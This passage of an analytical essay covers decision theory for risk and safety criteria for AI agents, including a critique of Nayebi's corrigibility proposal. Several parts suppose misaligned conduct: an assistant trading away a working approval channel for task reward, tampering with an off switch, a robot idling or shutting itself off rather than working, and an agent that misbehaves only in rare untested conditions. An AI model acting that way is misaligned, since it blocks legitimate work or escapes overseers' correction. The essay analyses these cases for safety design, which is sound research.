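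The standard deviation bound excludes such agents. If an additive rule satisfies the bound, then for any ε > 0, n copies of a gamble with a positive mean must together be worth more than (1 − ε) times n times that mean when n is large enough. Because the rule is additive, each copy must then be worth more than (1 − ε) times its mean, however small ε is. Since the agent is not risk loving, no copy is worth more than its mean, so the rule must value each copy at its mean.

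This also casts doubt on Armstrong's description of his conditions as considerably weaker than independence. For finite values of a other than 0, K_a belongs to an expected utility maximiser with constant risk aversion. An agent that maximises the mean of −e^(−0.1x), where x is the utility Armstrong fixes in advance, satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence. But it values one gamble at about −3.3 and 10,000 of them at about −33,000, so it violates the bound. Besides continuity, the bound requires the agent to care about the mean of one particular utility function and no other.

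An additive agent that can also evaluate unbounded gambles doesn't need the bound. Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2019) proved in *Monotone Additive Statistics on Heavy-Tailed Convolution Semigroups* that, on all gambles with a finite mean, the only additive rules that respect dominance are multiples of the mean. A central lemma shows that if two gambles lack heavy tails and one has a higher mean, we can add the same wide, independent noise to both so that its total is at least as likely as the other's to exceed any given level. Additivity then lets us cancel the noise. The worst-case rule isn't a counterexample because it assigns no finite value to a gamble without a lower limit.

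### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson had already attacked the idea that many gambles taken together are safer than one. He described offering some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and, by the figures in Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?*, only about one chance in 2,300 of losing money.

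Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser can't refuse one bet but accept a sequence of 100 if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the sequence. However the first 99 tosses turned out, he would refuse the last one, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Samuelson also imagined someone living at bare subsistence who might avoid any option that could involve a loss. Such a person would refuse the sequence however long it was.

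This doesn't contradict Armstrong's theorem, which is about utility rather than money. Samuelson's bet has a positive mean in dollars but, for his colleague, a negative mean in utility, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem applies to money only if the agent's utility is roughly proportional to money over the whole range of possible totals. Samuelson suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 to $1, because utility is nearly linear in money over a small enough range. This would divide the risk of the original bet, whereas taking a hundred full-sized bets adds to it. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, and others have stressed that accepting a long series of good bets after refusing one can still be consistent with expected utility, depending on the utility curve, if the single bet is acceptable at some levels of wealth. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy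 of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, calculated that someone with wealth W and utility −1/W needs at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and at least $1,103 to accept eleven.

Samuelson's argument has less force against an agent whose preferences violate independence. The argument moves from "he would refuse the last bet however the others turned out" to "99 bets are better than 100". According to Stefánsson, this step relies on event-wise dominance, the principle behind Savage's example of the businessman who should buy the property because he would buy it whoever won the election. Event-wise dominance is nearly as strong as independence, so anyone who rejects independence because of its treatment of risk has reason to reject event-wise dominance too. A weaker principle compares the options only given events that settle the result of every bet. It gives no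 reason to refuse the hundredth bet, because that bet wins in half of those cases.

For the agent that subtracts half the standard deviation, adding a 101st gamble raises the value of the package from 50 to about 50.75. But if the agent already knew the results of the first hundred, it would value the extra gamble at −4 and refuse it.

This means the agent has to commit to all the gambles together. Samuelson likewise did not allow his colleague to drop out halfway. If the agent can instead decide about each gamble as it comes, and foresees what it will do, it knows it will refuse the last one. The gamble before that is then effectively the last, so the agent refuses it too, and by the same reasoning refuses them all. Armstrong's theorem therefore holds only for an agent that judges whole plans and keeps to them. Such an agent faces all the difficulties that come with resolute choice.

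Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, uses this point against Buchak's risk-weighted theory. Under common assumptions about sequences of choices and how to frame them, rational agents follow their attitudes to long courses of action, and the theory then recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. Thoma argues that if we relax these assumptions, the theory no longer describes a steady disposition towards risk. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, describes the challenge such arguments pose, which is to explain why we shouldn't accept the simpler theory if the two agree in nearly all practical cases. The worst-case rule is also a risk-weighted rule, but its verdicts don't come to agree with those of expected utility theory, however many gambles we add.

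### What the theorem takes for granted

Several readers asked Armstrong where his utility function came from, since without independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem no longer provides one. One reader complained that the result shows only that if your preferences are loosely tied to those of an expectation maximiser, they match in some limit. Armstrong conceded that he had to decree the function in advance, but replied that his result was about the "expected" in "expected utility", not the "utility". That description is fair, but the agent still has a large choice to make before the theorem applies.

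Another reader pointed out that rescaling utility changes a lottery's standard deviation. Changing the unit is harmless because it multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, but moving the zero matters. If we add 1,000,000 to every utility, the total from the 10,000 gambles has a mean of 1,010,000. With ε = 10%, the bound guarantees only that this total is better than 909,000 for certain, which is less than the 1,000,000 the agent has if it refuses every gamble. So the theorem requires refusing every gamble to have a utility of zero.

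The standard deviation also treats gains and losses alike, and one commenter objected that people who fear losses don't. Armstrong answered that he had picked the simplest measure of spread and that others would also work. The objection matters much less for a long run of similar gambles, because the distribution of the total becomes increasingly symmetrical.

The new conditions don't stop all exploitation, since someone could still exploit an agent with Allais's preferences once. Armstrong claimed only that nobody can do this repeatedly, because an agent that expects many such offers will add them up and see the loss. He drew a comparison with insurance, which on average costs more than it pays out. His agent would probably insure its health but not its household appliances.

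The gambles also have to be independent. If one coin decides all 10,000, the total is either 110,000 or −90,000, and its spread relative to its mean is the same as for a single gamble. Even a 1% correlation between each pair raises the standard deviation of the total from 1,000 to about 10,050, slightly more than the mean.

Returns must also add rather than multiply. Samuelson's (1971) *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* deals with investments whose returns multiply. Suppose each round either raises an investor's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal probability, and utility is proportional to wealth. After 100 rounds, the mean is about 130 times the original stake, but the median is about half a percent of it. The standard deviation is more than 4,000 times the mean, and this ratio keeps growing with further rounds, so the bound never applies.

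The theorem also doesn't apply to a single gamble too large for the others to dilute. Take a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million, with a loss of 1 otherwise. Its mean is 9 and its standard deviation about 10,000. The agent that subtracts half the standard deviation, again with ε = 10%, would need about 31 million of these before the theorem required it to accept most of them. Armstrong (2009, *In conclusion*) accepts this limit. His example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your money and promises an astronomically large reward that you think almost certainly won't come. He writes that you have to use expected utility if you expect to meet enough such muggers, but not otherwise. For rare and extreme gambles he prefers a rule that penalises enormous standard deviations, and he regards expected utility there as "just another choice, rather than a logical necessity".

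## Choosing a decision criterion for an AI agent

Anyone who builds an autonomous AI agent has to give it a decision criterion, at least implicitly. Suppose the designer wants the agent to do a job without causing some disaster. The designer could penalise the risk of disaster, cap it, ban it, or tell the agent to minimise it before considering anything else. These instructions violate different axioms and go wrong in different ways, so they are not just stricter or looser versions of the same instruction.

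### From preferences to rewards

The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent chooses an action. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the agent got there. Each step also brings a numerical reward. A policy specifies the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to find a policy with a high expected total reward. Future rewards are usually discounted by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1.

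Researchers often assume that maximising such a total can express any goal, which is called the reward hypothesis. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) worked out which preferences this holds for. They treated each complete sequence of steps as an outcome, so every policy yields a lottery over sequences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms then give each sequence a utility, but they don't relate the utilities of sequences that share some of their steps. A robot at a junction could therefore satisfy the axioms and still prefer to go left if it came from the north and right if it came from the south, just because of where it had been.

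Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude this with an axiom called memorylessness, which requires the agent to rank possible futures the same way whatever has happened before. Putting a step t in front of every future therefore can't change their order. Since utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, the step can only rescale them:

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0.

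Each step thus has a reward r and a multiplier m on everything that comes later. This is more general than ordinary discounting because the multiplier can vary from step to step. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) had already derived a utility of this kind from seven axioms. The discount factor in that utility depends on the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

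A fixed γ requires a stronger axiom, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) provides. A simplified version compares two lotteries over two futures and an event e. The first lottery gives e followed by the first future with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise the second future without e. The second lottery swaps the two futures. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the lotteries, so delaying a future by one step multiplies its importance by exactly γ.

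### Putting safety first at every step

All these results assume continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity for lotteries that carry a risk of disaster and keeps it for those that don't. It keeps completeness, transitivity and full independence for all lotteries, and adds two axioms.

- Memorylessness: after any event, the agent either ranks all futures as it would have without the event, or is indifferent between them all. In the second case the event is terminal, because nothing that follows it matters.
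- Safety First: a lottery with no risk of disaster is better than any lottery with some risk, however small the risk and however good the other outcomes.

Safety First applies only when one lottery has no risk of disaster and the other has some. Two rules therefore satisfy it: rule Z, which ranks every risk-free lottery above every risky one, and rule L, which always minimises the risk. Combined with full independence, Safety First implies rule L. Suppose one lottery has a 5% risk of disaster and another a 10% risk. Both contain a 5% chance of disaster. In the remaining 95% of cases, the first lottery is safe, while the second still has a risk of 5/95, or about 5.3%. By Safety First, the safe remainder is better, and by independence it stays better when we mix the shared 5% back in.

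Hausner's theorem leaves the number of priorities open, but here there are exactly two. If a lottery avoids disaster with probability α, and gives the safe lottery p when it does, its utility is

(α − 1, αu(p)),

where u is an ordinary utility function for safe outcomes. The first entry is minus the probability of disaster.

For sequences of events, a disaster has utility (−1, 0), and a safe terminal event e has utility (0, r(e)). If e is not terminal and τ follows it, then

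u(e followed by τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)).

The criterion does not discount the probability of a future disaster. The reward for e is multiplied by 1 + u₁(τ), the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe, so a disaster cancels all the reward the agent received before it.

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a small map on which an agent has four steps. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 10% risk of disaster, and grey states give rewards. From the green state, the agent goes left because that is safer, although the rewards are higher on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the rewards.

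As an invented example, suppose the left route from the green state leads through three grey steps worth 1 each, while the right route crosses one more risky state before two grey steps worth 100 each. Without discounting, going left has utility (−0.1, 2.7) and going right has utility (−0.19, 162). The agent goes left, and would still do so if the grey steps on the right were worth a billion.

#### One policy for every starting state

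In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some fixed policy is optimal from every starting state, and it never needs to randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same is true with lexicographic rewards if the agent discounts the future at every level of priority. (The abstract of the version that Shakerinava and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference makes the same claims.)

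This assumption excludes their own safety-first agent, because its recursion passes the probability of disaster back with a multiplier of exactly 1. The conclusion still holds for that agent if it discounts rewards, but the proof needs a different first step. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of eventual disaster that any policy can achieve from state s. If the agent only takes actions that leave the expected value of m unchanged at the next step, that expected value stays constant over time. Since m is 1 once disaster has struck, the probability of disaster cannot exceed m's starting value. All policies that use only these actions therefore minimise the risk, and finding the one with the highest reward is an ordinary discounted problem.

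The multiplier of 1 also means a disaster in a thousand years counts as much as one today. Suppose the agent runs forever and every step carries at least a 0.1% risk of disaster, whatever the agent does. Disaster is then certain under every policy, so every policy has utility (−1, 0), and the agent is indifferent between a risk of 0.1% per step and one of 50%. A fixed end date removes this indifference, provided the agent's state includes the time left. But if the agent can switch itself off without risk, it will do so immediately, whatever its task.

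### Four ways to ask for safety

Suppose a delivery robot has four options, and its designer has two models of their risks. Each option's expected value counts a disaster as 0. Two options have no chance of disaster in the simple model, but every option has some chance of it in the realistic model.

| Option | Expected value | Risk, simple model | Risk, realistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 | 0.0010% |
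| Detour | 2 | 0 | 0.0011% |
| Side street | 6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Shortcut | 10 | 2% | 2% |

The next table shows what the robot does under each criterion and which axioms the criterion violates. The penalty is 500 times the probability of disaster. Under the cap and the ban, all options that break the limit tie for last place.

| Criterion | Choice, simple model | Choice, realistic model | Forms of independence violated | Forms of continuity violated |
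|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 500 | side street | side street | none | none |
| Cap of 1% | side street | side street | all four | all three |
| Zero risk | detour | nothing is admissible | strict and full | all three |
| Lowest risk first | detour | stay idle | none | all three |

#### Penalty

A risk penalty that assigns the disaster a utility of −500 is ordinary expected utility, so it satisfies every axiom. Its weakness is that the robot will accept a disaster for a large enough gain. Here it accepts a 1% risk for any gain above 5, and if rewards have no upper limit, no finite penalty can rule out a given risk.

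When the options are fixed and finite in number, a large enough penalty can lead to the same choices as the lowest-risk rule. In the realistic model, a penalty above 2 million would make the robot stay idle, because even a one-in-a-million difference in risk would outweigh the detour's extra value of 2. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise accept that simpler scalar rewards may be enough if the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change.

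#### Cap

With a cap of 1%, the robot prefers the detour to the shortcut, whose 2% risk is too high. Now suppose the customer has a 50% chance of cancelling the delivery, an outcome with a value of 0 and no risk. The shortcut's overall risk falls to 1%, which meets the cap, so the robot now prefers the shortcut. This reversal violates even weak independence.

Violating continuity produces a jump in behaviour. If the estimated risk of the side street rises from 0.99% to 1.01%, the robot switches to the detour and the value falls from 6 to 2. Under the penalty, the robot also switches to the detour when the risk reaches 0.8%, but the two routes are equally good at that point, so a small error in the estimate loses very little value.

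Reinforcement learning has a standard framework for caps, the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits. If the robot may randomise, it can do better than always taking the side street by taking the shortcut one time in three, which raises the expected value to about 7.3 and the risk to exactly 1%. Randomising also removes the sudden jump, but the robot then chooses at random whether to take its most dangerous option.

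A constrained problem may also have no fixed policy that is best from every starting point. Suppose the robot sometimes starts on the far side of a yard that it can't cross without a 1% risk. After crossing, it has used up its risk allowance and must take the detour. If it starts at the junction, it should take the shortcut one time in three. The right choice at the junction thus depends on where the robot came from. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this difference to the axioms. They cite Bowling and colleagues for the claim that constrained processes violate both independence and continuity, whereas their own lexicographic agents violate only continuity.

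#### Zero risk

A ban on risk works well in the simple model, where the robot takes the best of the safe options. In the realistic model, the ban excludes every option, including staying idle, so the designer has to add a fallback. If the fallback is to maximize expected value, the robot follows rule Z and takes the shortcut, the most dangerous option. If the fallback is to minimize risk, using value to break ties, the robot follows rule L.

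Without a fallback, the ban satisfies and violates the same forms of independence as the possibility rule. It violates the strict form because mixing any two options with the same disaster makes them equally bad.

#### Lowest risk first

This criterion has a long history in finance. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) cites Roy's 1952 rule, under which an investor minimises the probability of falling below a disaster level. The paper claims that a lexicographic order follows from irreversible failure itself, because policies are hard to evaluate coherently without one, so the designer doesn't have to assume a special preference for survival.

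Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways to handle risk: minimizing it first (the lexicographic rule), capping it, and penalizing it. They test agents on a map where the direct path to a target crosses a dangerous zone. The lexicographic agent and an agent with a cap of zero walk around the zone. The agent with a penalty and an agent with a looser cap cut through part of it to save distance.

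That map has a risk-free path, but the realistic model of the delivery robot does not. There, the lexicographic robot stays idle because the detour would add a one-in-a-million risk. Rewarding deliveries has no effect on its behaviour, however large the reward. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where nobody would trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be uncommon.

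### Slack between priorities

One remedy is to let the robot give up a little safety for the sake of the task. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced slack variables to allow this in *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. At each level of priority, the agent keeps every policy whose value is close enough to the best achievable, then uses the next priority to choose among them. The order of priorities can also depend on the state. They tested the method on semi-autonomous driving and showed that it can produce behaviour that no weighted sum of the objectives would.

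With a slack of 0.1 percentage points, the robot in the realistic model treats idling and the detour as equally safe, so the task again affects its choice and it takes the detour. But allowing slack means giving up several axioms.

Suppose routes A, B and C have risks of 0, 0.6% and 1.2% and values of 2, 4 and 6, and the slack is 1 percentage point. If the robot compares routes in pairs, it prefers B to A, because the difference in risk is within the slack and B has the higher value. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in risk exceeds the slack. The robot's preferences form a cycle, like those of the academic whom the dean exploited.

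Measuring slack from the safest available option avoids the cycle but makes the robot's choice depend on which other routes are open. When all three routes are open, the robot may accept risks of up to 1%, so it takes the 0.6% route. If the risk-free route, which the robot wasn't going to use, is closed, the robot may accept risks of up to 1.6% and switches to the 1.2% route. No complete and transitive ranking of the routes would produce both choices.

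Like rounding the probabilities in rule L, slack violates independence, because mixing can shrink a difference in risk until it falls within the allowance. Small allowances can also add up. A robot that accepts an extra 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 decisions has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster, so the designer has to divide a single allowance among all the decisions.

Other researchers keep the priorities strict. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of reinforcement learning from a single objective to an ordered list, for settings with linear transitions and rewards. *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety before reward and trains agents in several phases, using recorded data without exploration. According to the paper, earlier lexicographic methods relied on continual exploration and usually handled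 only one kind of safety cost.

### Weights in place of priorities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), a prominent proposal, uses lexicographic language but relies on ordinary weights. Nayebi wants to build agents that are corrigible, meaning that they remain open to correction and shutdown by humans. In the basic model, an assistant sends a message and then acts, waits for approval, or switches itself off. If it waits, a human either approves the action or switches the assistant off. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities.

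- U₁, deference: 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
- U₂, switch access: minus the expected change in whether the off switch works.
- U₃, truthfulness: 1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, low impact: minus the average change in how well a set of other goals could be achieved.
- U₅, the task: a number between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease down the list and satisfy three further conditions:

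α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅, and α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅,

where |c| is the smallest possible non-zero impact penalty. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference term by 2α₁, while the other terms can fall by at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. By the first condition, the gain is always larger, so the assistant always waits. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and chooses the message with the least impact. Among the policies that do all this, it picks the one that is best for the task.

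If B = 1 and |c| = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. A sum with finite weights is a single utility function, so the agent satisfies continuity and belongs with the penalty criterion, although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic. The agent behaves as if it had strict priorities only because the model contains no small differences at the higher levels. If |c| were 0.001, the weight on low impact would have to be more than 2,000 times the weight on the task, and if penalties could be arbitrarily small, no finite weights would be enough.

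The difference matters when probabilities can vary by small amounts. Suppose the assistant could raise its chance of waiting as intended from 99.9% to 100% by improving a faulty approval channel. With the weights above, this adds 0.001 × 2 × 34 = 0.068 to its utility, so it would refuse if the improvement reduced its task reward by more than 0.068 units. A lexicographic agent would make the improvement however much task reward it lost.

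Nayebi motivates the design by proving that no single scalar reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain class, but the proposed agent also maximises the discounted sum of a single number. The difference in corrigibility comes from what the reward measures. The proof sets a reward of zero after shutdown and a large reward for tampering, whereas the new utilities reward deference directly.

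#### Learned utilities and many rounds

Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly. In a single round, the bound is C(e₁ + 4e₂), where e₁ is how far the agent falls short of the best policy and e₂ is the error in its learned utility. With the weights above, C is about 11, so if both errors are 0.001, the failure probability is at most about 5.5%. The abstract gives the utility error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be below e₂ in every possible history. This is a stronger requirement, because an average error can be tiny even when the agent is badly wrong about a rare situation, where one would most want the guarantee.

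For many rounds, the theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while S is more than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are larger. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Reinforcement learning commonly uses values above 0.9. This limit is much stricter than the one Nayebi notes, which is that raising the top weight alone can't meet the condition when γ is at least 1/2. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards in that case.

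The bound on failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹ for T rounds. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, this is about 1.1 billion, so the bound is useful only if the errors are extremely small. Such an agent might still behave well over many rounds, but the proof gives little assurance that it would.

### Estimating whether a risk is zero

A designer who bans risk, or who uses a possibility rule, needs to know whether a probability is exactly zero. A single failure in testing proves that failure is possible, but no number of successful trials proves that its probability is zero. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If its failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. At 95% confidence, the trials therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. Ruling out rates above one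 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

These figures are also valid only if the trials resemble the situations the agent will meet in use. An agent that fails only when it finds an unlocked door may pass every test in a building where all the doors are locked.

Lowest risk first needs exact comparisons of risk rather than exact zeros, but these are also hard to get. Telling the robot's idling risk of 0.0010% from the detour's 0.0011% at the usual 95% level would take about 80 million trials of each. With much less data, chance errors largely determine which option looks safer, and the rule gives that difference priority over everything else.

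Language models raise another difficulty. They score each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and convert the scores into probabilities with a function that is always positive. Every text of finite length therefore has some probability, including any command that would cause the disaster, so the ban excludes every policy that lets the model issue commands freely. In practice, some texts do become impossible, because computers round very small numbers to zero and designers often restrict the model to its most likely tokens. But which texts become impossible depends on the number format or a sampling setting, not on how dangerous they are.

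An agent that estimates its risks is better off with a penalty, or with a cap if the designer can tolerate the reversals. With either, a small error in a very small probability makes little difference, except close to the cap. Bans and strict priorities are more suitable when the designer controls the environment. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that one possible top priority is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect.

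### Computing what is possible

To verify a system formally, engineers start from a model that lists its states and transitions. If the model is finite, they can calculate whether an outcome is certain, possible or impossible without knowing how large the probabilities are. They draw the states as points, with an arrow for each transition that has non-zero probability.

Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, outcome A is possible if and only if some path of transitions with positive probability leads from the start to A. In a finite model, A is certain, meaning it has probability 1, if such a path to A remains from every state the agent can reach before A. From any of these states, the agent then has a chance of at least q > 0 of reaching A within some fixed number of steps. The probability that it misses A in k such periods is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which approaches zero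 as k grows.

Suppose a robot tries to unlock a stiff door, and each attempt succeeds with probability 10%. If it keeps trying, the door will open with probability 1, and this would also be true if the chance per attempt were 90% or one in a million. Now suppose each attempt also has a one-in-a-billion chance of snapping the key. This adds an arrow to the graph, leading to a state from which the robot can never open the door, so opening it is possible but no longer certain. The three-class rule uses the same three classes as this example: certain, possible but not certain, and impossible. Like the graph, it leaves out the sizes of probabilities between 0 and 1.

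A similar calculation finds the policies that a ban on risk permits.

1. Remove the disaster state from the graph.
2. Remove every action that has an arrow to a removed state.
3. Remove every state that has no actions left, unless it is a safe end state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If the starting state is kept, the agent can avoid disaster with certainty by using only the remaining actions, and it can choose among them by expected reward. If the starting state is removed, every policy risks disaster, and the designer learns before deployment that the ban would leave the agent with no permitted action.

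The result is reliable only if the list of possible transitions is accurate. Changing a transition's probability from 10% to 90% has no effect, but leaving out a one-in-a-billion transition can make a risky policy look safe. The possibility rule has the same weakness.

If an agent can be any computer program, there may be no algorithm that decides whether an outcome is possible. Nayebi considers whether a given agent in a given environment has a non-zero probability of ever violating corrigibility. For any program, one can build an agent that does nothing unless the program finishes, and then misbehaves. Deciding whether this agent can misbehave means deciding whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. Nayebi concludes that overseers must restrict the kinds of agents they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or rely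 on detecting problems and responding to them.

Nayebi also claims that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps is zero, which is too strong if taken literally. An agent could pick random true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if they make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is above zero exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can decide this for every formula. If the formula has 100 variables and only one combination works, the agent misbehaves with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so no realistic number of test runs would reveal it. An exhaustive search of the agent's possible runs would always settle the question, but each additional coin toss the agent makes can double the number of runs to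 search.
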